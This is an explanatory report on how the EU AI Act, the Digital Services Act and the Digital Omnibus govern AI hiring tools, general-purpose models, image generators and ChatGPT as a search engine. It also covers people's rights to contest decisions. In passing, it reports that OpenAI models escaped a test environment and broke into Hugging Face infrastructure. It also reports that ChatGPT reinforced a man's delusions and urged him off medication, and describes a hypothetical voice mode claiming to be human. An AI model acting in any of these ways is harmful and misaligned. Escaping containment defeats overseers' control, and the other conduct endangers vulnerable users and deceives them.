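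The AI Office has drafted a template questionnaire with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, deployers must use the template once it is final. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the Commission has invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. After the Omnibus, deployers can reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require. That saves work, but a privacy assessment may not cover whether a hiring tool treats career gaps fairly.

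### Where the loop can break

The Act requires the vendor to collect data but is less clear about where the data should come from. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or "may be collected through other sources". The supermarket has to inform the vendor only "where relevant". The vendor could therefore base its monitoring mainly on figures it already has, such as how often the software crashes and how often recruiters accept its recommendations.

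The second figure can look excellent even when the tool is unfair. Recruiters who trust the ranking will interview the people at the top, and the vendor records their choices as agreement with the tool. If the supermarket is happy with the staff it hires, that looks like further proof of the tool's quality. Nobody learns how well the applicant in 1,412th place would have done the job, because nobody interviewed her. The European Commission gives hiring as an example of a decision where it can be difficult to assess whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone.

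No article in the loop requires the employer or the vendor to ask applicants about their experience, even though applicants may know things that the companies don't. An applicant who returned to work after two years of parental leave knows that she has a gap in her CV and may quickly suspect that it counted against her. She cannot prove it from one rejection, but if she shared her suspicion, the vendor would know to test for something it might not have considered. It could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap and compare their scores. This test costs little and needs no data about real applicants.

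Harm to some groups is also difficult to measure because companies often do not know which people belong to those groups. EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of data about ethnicity or health. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows the vendor and the supermarket to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including artificial data, would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. For employers, the article "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. It also forbids passing the data to other parties. The supermarket could probably tell the vendor that disabled applicants reached the shortlist half as often as others, but it could not send the records behind that figure, so the vendor would have more trouble finding the cause.

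### Which of these duties apply today?

Article 113 sets when each part of the Act begins to apply. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the definition of a high-risk system and Articles 9, 20, 26 and 27. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX and have no special date, so they apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for incident reporting.

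For AI in certain regulated products, the original Act had delayed the definition of high-risk systems "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The new wording delays only the three sections, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both articles as in force for those products since 2 August 2026. If Digital Policy Alert is right, the Omnibus brought two duties forward by a year, although it was meant to give companies more time.

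That reading is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. The rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet, so it is unclear which systems Articles 72 and 73 could cover. Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether their systems meet requirements that do not apply yet either. The monitoring plan is part of documentation that providers do not yet have to write. A recital to the Omnibus also groups both articles with the other high-risk requirements for AI in machinery, which should apply by August 2028.

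The vendor of the CV-screening tool very probably has no duty under the Act today to monitor it or to report incidents. The strongest evidence is Article 111(2), which exempts systems that are on the market before the postponed rules begin in December 2027 and whose design then stays largely unchanged. Every hiring tool now on sale meets the first condition. The exemption covers the whole Act apart from the practices banned in Article 5, so it includes the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. Neither the amended articles nor the recitals expressly settle the point, and a cautious vendor might keep records anyway.

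The exemption covers customers as well as vendors because it applies to "operators", which Article 3 defines to include deployers. A supermarket that buys an exempt tool therefore has no duty under the Act to monitor it, and a private hospital could use such a tool without a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid large repairs. Suppose the vendor of an exempt tool learns in 2028 that the tool penalises career gaps. Rebuilding the ranking model might count as a significant change, which would require the vendor to meet all the high-risk requirements, while removing one scoring rule might not. The vendor may prefer the smaller repair even if it works less well, or make no repair, since Article 20 does not apply to an exempt tool. Discrimination law still gives both companies a reason to act.

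### Models with systemic risk

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have duties after release. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, and protect them against theft and attack. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

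Providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply. Its monitoring measures go further than Article 72 in mentioning people outside the company. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from end users, opening anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults and holding regular talks with affected groups, but a company can choose others. Companies that follow the Code are also expected to update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are similar to those in Article 73, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

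The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. Its Commitment 8, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), divides the work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company might have a board committee oversee the work, senior managers each own particular risks, a chief risk officer monitor them, and internal auditors check that the arrangements work. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing a large model can be expensive, and a risk team without its own would have to compete for it with the engineers building the next model.

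In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to the testing of a model before it goes on the market, so if an unreleased model caused the same damage during a test, its developer might argue that it did not have to report the incident.

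The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations object that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

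### The ban on intimate-image systems

Since 2 December 2026, the amended Article 5 has banned providers from offering AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans using a system for either purpose. Both bans apply whether or not the system is high-risk.

The ban also covers general image generators that their providers did not intend for this use. Such a system is unlawful if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce the banned material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and "correct observed or reported misuse". The recitals suggest filters on prompts and outputs, tools that detect abuse, and procedures for people to report material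 and have the provider act on it.

Suppose an image generator refuses all direct requests for nude pictures of real people when it launches. Three months later, users discover that it will produce them if they describe the picture as a medical illustration, and a woman reports a fake image of herself. According to the AI Act's recitals, the provider should take adequate corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released it. A company can update its own website but cannot change copies of an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

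The woman does not need to be a customer or to have used the generator. Her report has more legal weight than anything an applicant might tell the vendor of the CV-screening tool. If the provider has no adequate means of correcting the misuse she reports, its system may fall under the ban. The Act sets no deadline for the correction and does not require the provider to tell her what it did. The ban also applies to systems already on the market.

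## Which law governs a chatbot that is also a search engine?

Both the DSA and the AI Act govern ChatGPT. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to it as a search engine, although people also use it to draft letters, write code and talk about their problems. The AI Act applies to the whole system but requires much less of a general chatbot than of a hiring tool. The Digital Omnibus is meant to fit the two laws together, partly by having officials start from the company's DSA paperwork.

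### The designation

The Commission designated ChatGPT's search function on 31 August 2026. The function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports 364 million users for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT figure. PYMNTS reported that a spokesperson confirmed the company's published EU figures cover only search, so they exclude people who use ChatGPT without ever triggering a search.

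Some press reports say that the extra duties begin at the end of November or December 2026, but the European Commission gives January 2027.

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT's search function fits this definition fairly easily, since it searches the web and writes an answer with links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a recital of the AI Act that describes chatbots working this way as search engines. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) also argued for judging a service by what it does, whether or not it shows a list of links. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI had accepted the search engine label for the DSA's general duties in its transparency reports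 since 2024. The main dispute is about ChatGPT's other functions.

### Does the risk assessment cover the chat?

Suppose a voter in Ghent asks ChatGPT who is standing in her local election, and ChatGPT searches the web and lists the candidates. She then asks which of them would suit someone worried about rents, and ChatGPT answers without searching and gets one candidate's position wrong. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the list of candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Both answers appear in the same conversation, so the voter may not notice that ChatGPT didn't search for the second.

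The name in a designation decision does not settle which of a service's features are covered. Il Sole 24 Ore pointed out that the Commission designated simply "ChatGPT", although only some of its features resemble a search engine. But the Commission also designated Snapchat by name, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it did so for the social network, not the messaging service. WhatsApp's designation in January 2026 was likewise based on the users of its public Channels feature.

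The main argument for including the chat comes from Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. Chat and search are hard to separate because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so a wrong polling date given from memory is partly a failure to search. An assessor who sampled only the answers that used the web would never find that mistake. The risk assessment must also cover OpenAI's advertising system, which would be hard to assess without looking at conversations. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026 and initially chose them partly by the topic of the conversation.

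In practice, an assessment limited to web searches could miss serious harm to mental well-being, which Article 34 covers. Some of the most serious harms that people have reported came from long conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a *New York Times* investigation in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

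On the other side, the legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. Barata thinks the law should distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers, even when those answers began with a search. The Commission's reliance on a count of search users also supports a narrow reading. And if every feature that shares an app with a designated one were a "related system", Snapchat's private messages would be one too, and designating a service for a particular function would mean little.

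Lorente and Gardhouse take the broadest view, arguing that a model answering from its training data does the same job as a search engine, so all of ChatGPT's users should count. This seems to stretch the definition too far, since a model with no web access doesn't search any websites. Their argument about custom GPTs is stronger. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others, much as people publish posts on a platform. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use them, but Lorente and Gardhouse still want the risk assessment to cover them.

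The dispute is fairly narrow, because OpenAI can't reasonably leave the model out of its risk assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if the chat is not a related system, Article 34 still applies to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and to how OpenAI designed the model that does this. It should also cover the effect on news publishers, who may lose readers when ChatGPT summarises their articles. The Ghent voter's second question followed directly from a search, so it arguably belongs to her use of the search engine. The hard case is a conversation with no search in it, such as weeks of talk about somebody's delusions.

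OpenAI will be the first to decide whether the assessment due in January covers ChatGPT's chat as well as its search. The Commission can challenge that decision, since its new investigative powers extend to the functions behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system". The scope will also affect how often OpenAI has to repeat the assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects assessments to be more dynamic for generative AI than for older services, because companies keep updating their models and features. For example, a feature that lets ChatGPT remember a user's earlier conversations might need an assessment before launch if chat is covered, but might not if only search is.

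### Why does the label matter for liability?

Very large platforms and very large search engines have the same duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Whether a service is classed as a platform or a search engine matters more for users' rights to complain, which are weaker against a search engine, and for who is liable when something on the service is unlawful.

EU law protects companies that store other people's material. Suppose someone falsely claims on Reddit that a named plumber has a conviction for fraud. Reddit is generally not liable for the post unless it learns that the post is illegal and fails to remove it quickly. This protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, rests on the idea that the user supplied the words and the company only stored them.

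If ChatGPT invents the same conviction, no user has supplied the words. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output was third-party material, because the DSA defines a platform as a kind of hosting service, which stores information that its users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse agree that ChatGPT's answers fall outside that definition, but argue that users' prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs fall under it, since users write both and OpenAI stores them.

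The label probably matters less than this suggests. Being labelled a platform would have given OpenAI a better argument but not immunity, because a court would still have to decide who provided the false statement about the plumber. A Commission decision about user numbers and risk duties would not settle that question.

Being labelled a search engine also does not rule out a safe harbour. The DSA protects intermediaries that transmit information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it, but it does not place search engines in any of these three categories. The Council of the EU proposed giving them the protection for temporary storage, but the final law left this out. Lorente and Gardhouse think search engines are hosting services, which would give them at least part of the protection.

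The source of the mistake could therefore decide a case. If ChatGPT made up the conviction, OpenAI would struggle to use any of the three protections. If ChatGPT accurately summarised a false newspaper article and linked to it, OpenAI could argue that it had only passed on someone else's information. Many answers combine several sources with the model's own wording, and the DSA has no clear rule for them. If no safe harbour applied, the plumber would still have to win under ordinary national law, such as defamation law.

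### One supervisor under the AI Act

Article 75(1) puts ChatGPT under the AI Office twice over, because ChatGPT is a very large service and because OpenAI built it on its own model. For systems that a company builds on its own model, the European Union left four areas to national authorities:

- AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks;
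- certain systems that financial institutions, police forces or border authorities provide;
- AI for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not cover systems inside a very large service. A national authority would supervise a separate tool that OpenAI sold to courts for researching case law, but if OpenAI built the same tool into ChatGPT's search engine, the wording of Article 75 would make the AI Office its supervisor.

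For ChatGPT itself, the uncertainty is therefore mostly about the DSA.

| Situation | Do the DSA's strictest rules apply? | Who enforces the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches the web for election candidates | Yes | AI Office |
| ChatGPT discusses whom to vote for without searching | Disputed | AI Office |
| Someone uses a custom GPT that another user published | Disputed | AI Office, as regards OpenAI |
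| Another company builds a small chatbot on OpenAI's model | No | National authority for the chatbot, AI Office for the model |

Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect the premises of companies that provide these systems, order them to preserve data, and require access to an AI system and an explanation of how it works. The AI Office can also ask for information informally. A company may decline to answer, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. If the AI Office requests the information by formal decision, the company must reply.

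If the company offers to fix a problem during an investigation, Article 75b lets the AI Office make that promise binding and close the case. Otherwise, under Article 75c, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and can then order changes and impose a fine. If the company still refuses to comply, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. It must publish its final decisions. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office must answer within four months whether it will.

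A single supervisor saves OpenAI from dealing with 27 countries' authorities and keeps two authorities from reaching opposite conclusions about the same chatbot, but it also concentrates power. Verfassungsblog's article raises the concern that the Commission is both a political body and the sole enforcer of the DSA's special rules, while the United States is threatening trade retaliation over them. The Omnibus also gives the Commission the AI Act cases against the same companies, so political pressure could slow enforcement of both laws at once. A small national authority might be more independent of trade policy, but it would have more trouble examining a system like ChatGPT.

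### The DSA's paperwork comes first

According to Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for an AI system that is or forms part of a very large service. The AI Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

For example, a new ban covers AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against making fake intimate images. If OpenAI's DSA assessment covers the risk that ChatGPT will produce such images, it should describe the filters that prevent this, and the independent auditor should examine them. The Commission's DSA staff then read the assessment and the audit report, and may ask the AI Office whether the ban applies. If the filters look weak, the AI Office can open its own investigation. OpenAI would have to explain its filters only once. The authorities should also take each other's fines into account, so that the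 total for the same conduct stays proportionate.

The saving for ChatGPT is fairly small at present, because the AI Act does not require a full risk assessment of a chatbot that is not high-risk. It could be larger for a professional network that is a very large platform and ranks job applicants for employers, because from December 2027 the network may need to assess its ranking tool under both laws.

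But the DSA would require the network to examine how its whole service affects society, while the AI Act would require it to show that one tool is accurate enough, that people can oversee it, and that its data are suitable. The network could report honestly under the DSA that it found little discrimination across its service, and still miss that the tool marks down Portuguese CVs with a career gap. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, says more generally that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act.

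If OpenAI decides that its DSA assessment covers only search, the assessment may contain nothing about image generation or long emotional conversations. The AI Office, whose first point of entry is that assessment, would then have to examine those risks from scratch. It may do so under Article 75a, since a recital cannot take away the powers in that article. But an office with many systems to supervise could easily give priority to risks that a company has already documented. DSA staff do not have to consult the AI Office either, since under recital 32 they only "may" ask for its opinion.

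### Can officials share what they learn?

Suppose the Commission's DSA staff demand OpenAI's internal tests of election answers, and the tests also show that ChatGPT's voice mode sometimes tells users it is human, which could break the AI Act's transparency rules. The AI Office is part of the Commission too, but under recital 32 it may use the tests only if OpenAI agrees, and OpenAI has reason to refuse because the tests could be used against it.

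The articles are stricter than the recital because they don't mention consent. Article 75a(8) of the AI Act restricts the use of information that the AI Office collects under that article to the purposes of the Act. Article 79 of the DSA likewise restricts the use of what the Commission obtains through information requests, interviews and inspections to the purposes of the DSA. A company could perhaps waive a protection that exists for its benefit, as the recital implies, but no article expressly allows it.

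The limits exist because a company that has to hand over documents should know what it is suspected of, so that it can defend itself. If officials could reuse everything, they might use a broad DSA request to look for breaches of other laws. Companies would then have good reason to answer every request as narrowly as possible.

Article 79's wording does not cover the yearly risk assessment, because OpenAI must send it to the Commission without being asked. Recital 32 is broader and covers any information "obtained pursuant to one Regulation", which seems to include the assessment. But the recital also makes the assessment the starting point for examining the AI system, which would make little sense if the AI Office needed OpenAI's permission to use it. The better reading is probably that the AI Office can use the assessment and the audit report, but not the additional evidence that DSA investigators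 demand from the company.

That evidence is likely to be the most revealing, because a company writes its risk assessment knowing that regulators and eventually the public will read it. The AI Office can send OpenAI its own request for the voice tests, but only if it knows they exist, and it is unclear whether a DSA official is allowed to tell it.

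## What can users and affected people demand?

Companies owe most of the duties described so far to regulators. Both laws also give people rights to demand information about a decision, contest it and seek a remedy. These rights are much stronger for someone who posts on a social network than for someone who applies for a job or asks a search engine a question.

Suppose a cancer patient posts a photo of her mastectomy scar on Instagram, and an automated filter removes it as nudity. Suppose also that a supermarket's CV-screening tool ranks a job applicant 1,412th because she took two years of parental leave, and the supermarket sends her a standard rejection email.

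### Finding out

Article 17 of the DSA requires Instagram to send the patient a statement of reasons. Instagram must tell her what it did to the photo, which law or Instagram rule it relied on, whether software found the photo or made the decision, and how she can appeal. The duty also covers less visible penalties, such as showing a post to fewer people because it breaks the rules. Platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* describes the database as the first of its kind.

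In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain clearly in their terms how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms and human review. They must also apply those terms with due regard for fundamental rights. They can still set strict rules, such as a ban on nudity.

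Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to determine what people see, and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user. TikTok, Facebook and Instagram let people turn off the personalised feed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, covers these options in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It advises platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards profiling, and to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiling option is on.

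The DSA rights already apply, although Article 38 will bind ChatGPT only from January 2027. The AI Act's rights are taking effect more slowly. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. These duties don't help the applicant, because they never talk to the CV-screening tool or see anything it produces.

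Article 26(11) should help the applicant, because it requires an employer that uses a high-risk system from Annex III to inform the people about whom the system makes, or helps to make, decisions. Article 26(7) requires employers to tell their workers and the workers' representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but the applicant does not work there yet. Both duties start in December 2027. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's text, lets member states and collective agreements give workers better protection. Without such a rule, the supermarket would not breach the AI Act today by rejecting the applicant without mentioning the tool.

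### Contesting a decision

Under Article 20 of the DSA, the patient can complain to Instagram free of charge for at least six months after the removal. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and Instagram may not decide them solely by automated means. If her complaint shows that the photo broke no rule, Instagram must restore it without undue delay.

She can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national coordinator has certified under Article 21. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are now eleven such bodies, all free to users. Instagram must cooperate with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

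People who report content have similar rights. Article 16 lets anyone, with or without an account, report illegal content to a hosting service. The service must decide what to do and tell them the result. If a stranger reposted the patient's photo alongside illegal abuse and Instagram refused to act on her report, she could contest the refusal in the same two ways. Most small platforms are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 27.

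These procedures deal with posts and accounts, so they are of little use against a harmful feed. A teenager whose feed shows 100 diet videos in a row has no moderation decision to contest, and each video may be lawful and within the platform's rules. The platform has to cover this harm in its risk assessment but doesn't have to cover it in its complaints system.

The AI Act has no equivalent of Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The supermarket would have to explain what role the tool played and the main elements of the decision, but it would not have to reconsider the application.

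Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Like the rules on monitoring and incident reports, however, it depends on a definition of high-risk systems that does not apply until December 2027, so the applicant very probably cannot use it yet. The exemption for older systems could also defeat her claim later, because under the Act an employer that uses an exempt tool does not have to notify applicants or give them an explanation.

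Data protection law gives her more for now. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and where it allows them, people can generally ask for human review. The recruiters read only the top 100 CVs, so she has a good argument that software alone rejected her. She can also ask the supermarket whether it made an automated decision about her, although she may not think to ask. The EDPB has not ruled out treating a recommender's choice of content as such a decision if the consequences are serious enough, which might one day help the teenager.

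### Obtaining a remedy

Under Article 53 of the DSA, the patient can complain to her country's Digital Services Coordinator, either herself or through an organisation. Where appropriate, the coordinator forwards the complaint to its counterpart in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. She has a right to be heard and to learn the status of her complaint, but not to a particular outcome.

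Article 54 lets users seek compensation in court for losses that a breach of the DSA causes. The patient whose personal photo was removed by mistake would struggle to use it, because a mistaken removal is not necessarily a breach and the loss is hard to value in money. A shop that lost a month's sales because Instagram suspended its account without giving reasons would have a better case.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The article has applied since August 2026, and people can use it to complain about breaches of rules already in force, such as the duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot. The applicant could complain today, but the supermarket has probably not broken any AI Act rule that applies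 yet. The Act also gives her no right to compensation. To seek it, she would have to rely on discrimination law and would need evidence held by the supermarket and the vendor.

| | Patient whose photo Instagram removed | Applicant whom the tool ranked 1,412th |
|---|---|---|
| What she learns today | What Instagram did, under which rule, and whether software was involved | Nothing under the AI Act |
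| What she learns from December 2027 | The same | That the employer used the tool and, if she asks, its role in the decision, unless the tool is exempt |
| Who must tell her | Instagram | The employer, never the vendor |
| Who must reconsider | Instagram | Nobody under the AI Act; perhaps the employer under data protection law |
| What she can force without going to court | A new decision about the photo | From December 2027, an explanation |
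| Whether she can make anyone correct the software | No | No |

### The gap for search engine users

The DSA has what the European Commission (2025) calls a "tiered approach", with basic duties for all intermediaries and additional ones for hosting services and online platforms. Many of the rights to contest a decision come from these additional duties. Search engines are intermediaries, and the largest have heavy duties to assess risks, but their users don't have most of those rights.

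| DSA article | Right | Who must respect it | Does it cover search engine users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms and conditions | All intermediaries | Yes |
| 16 | Reporting illegal content and receiving a decision | Hosting services | Only if the search engine counts as a hosting service |
| 17 | Statement of reasons | Hosting services | Only if the search engine counts as a hosting service |
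| 20 | Internal complaint | Online platforms | No |
| 21 | Outside dispute body | Online platforms | No |
| 27 | Explanation of the recommender | Online platforms | No |
| 38 | Recommender without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | Probably, if the search engine is very large |
| 53 | Complaint to a national coordinator | All intermediaries | Yes |
| 54 | Compensation | All intermediaries | Yes |

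Article 38 probably applies to search engines, since it names them expressly. Some doubt remains because the DSA defines a recommender system as something that an online platform uses, which, read literally, would exclude search engines. But that reading would make Article 38's mention of them pointless.

Articles 16 and 17 apply to a search engine only if it is a hosting service, which is unsettled. Even if it is, its users would not gain the rights in Articles 20, 21 and 27, which cover online platforms. Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) describes a platform as a hosting service that also disseminates users' information to the public at their request, which a search engine does not normally do.

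Suppose that ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine, repeatedly gives the voter in Ghent the wrong address for her polling station. Under Article 12 of the DSA, OpenAI must give her a way to contact it that does not rely solely on automated tools. She can also complain to Belgium's coordinator. But the DSA gives her no right to have OpenAI reconsider the answer or to take the dispute to an outside body. The plumber whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a fraudster may be worse off, because Articles 53 and 54 protect "recipients of the service", meaning its users, and he may never have used ChatGPT.

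A search engine can still accept complaints voluntarily. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints in the second half of 2025 but did not report how many led to a change (Maynard, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*). The Commission could also press a very large search engine to create a complaints procedure to reduce systemic risk under Article 35. That would help the voter in practice but would not give her a right of her own.

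### How often do people complain, and do they win?

The European Commission reported that by February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them. The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Using the companies' reports, Maynard found that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed.

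People mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They also vary widely between companies. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users appealed, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop Shein 93.5%. Differences in moderation quality are unlikely to explain all of this variation, and Maynard warns that the companies define a complaint differently.

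Platforms may also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones. They did so about 1.65 million times in the same six months, and YouTube accounted for more than 1.5 million of these suspensions.

Very few people take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them.

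That success rate is misleading, because a body cannot review a removed post without a copy. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, examined the 2025 reports of several bodies, including User Rights in Berlin, where two of them work. In cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions on the basis that information was missing, and users won nearly all of those by default.

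Figures for cases in which a dispute body saw the content are therefore more informative. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), this Irish body received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, up from 59% in its previous report. People who take a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most, but platforms evidently make many mistakes that their own complaints systems do not catch.

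Users who win a case do not always get the outcome the dispute body recommended. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta, the owner of Instagram. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. If the patient went to User Rights, she would probably win her case and still not get her photo back. Appeals Centre Europe had a similar problem with Google, which supplied two of the more than 850 pieces of content the centre requested.

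Dispute bodies have an interest in presenting themselves as useful and the platforms as uncooperative, because the platforms pay their fees. But the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study for the European Commission, also identified problems with the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. It concluded that the system works but that its effectiveness depends partly on good-faith cooperation.

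Platforms complain that they pay even when they win. Article 21, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the bodies charge users a "nominal fee". None does, because users can choose between bodies and would avoid one that charged. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of five euros but never collected it, and Hungary abolished its body's fee of about ten euros in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an industry group that includes platforms, argue that the bodies now have a reason to attract many cases instead of good ones.

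User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, which gives the argument some support. But about half of those rejections concerned disputes outside the scope of Article 21, which Eder and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about what the system covers. A small fee would discourage some hopeless cases, but it might also discourage the patient, who only wants one photo back.

### What Meta has agreed to change

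The right to complain is less useful when the form is hard to find. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content, and that users who appealed could not explain why or attach evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made commitments by Meta legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

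The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the changes. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will fill in details it already has, such as the address of the post. It will also remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. By the end of March 2027, the patient should be able to explain that her photo shows a surgical scar and attach a letter from her doctor.

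The commitments do not guarantee that anyone at Meta will read the letter carefully. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, points out that better forms do not solve the problem of wrongly suspended accounts, and that Meta appears to automate part of its complaint handling too. The campaign group Repro Uncensored says it has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year. It wants Meta to explain who examines the evidence, and it wants the Commission to push for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. It has no other open case about Meta's moderation or complaint procedures.

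### Single cases and patterns

Even a perfect complaints system would mainly correct individual decisions. Instagram could restore the patient's photo without changing the filter, which would then remove the next patient's photo. If 500 patients complained and got their photos back, Article 20 would still not require Instagram to examine what the complaints had in common.

The DSA also does not expressly require the company to use complaints in its yearly risk assessment. Article 34 gives it considerable freedom to choose its evidence. As Eder and colleagues note, Article 35 lists carrying out the dispute bodies' decisions as a possible way to reduce risk, but the company can choose other measures. The AI Act leaves a similar gap, since an employer normally has to pass an applicant's objection on to the vendor only "where relevant".

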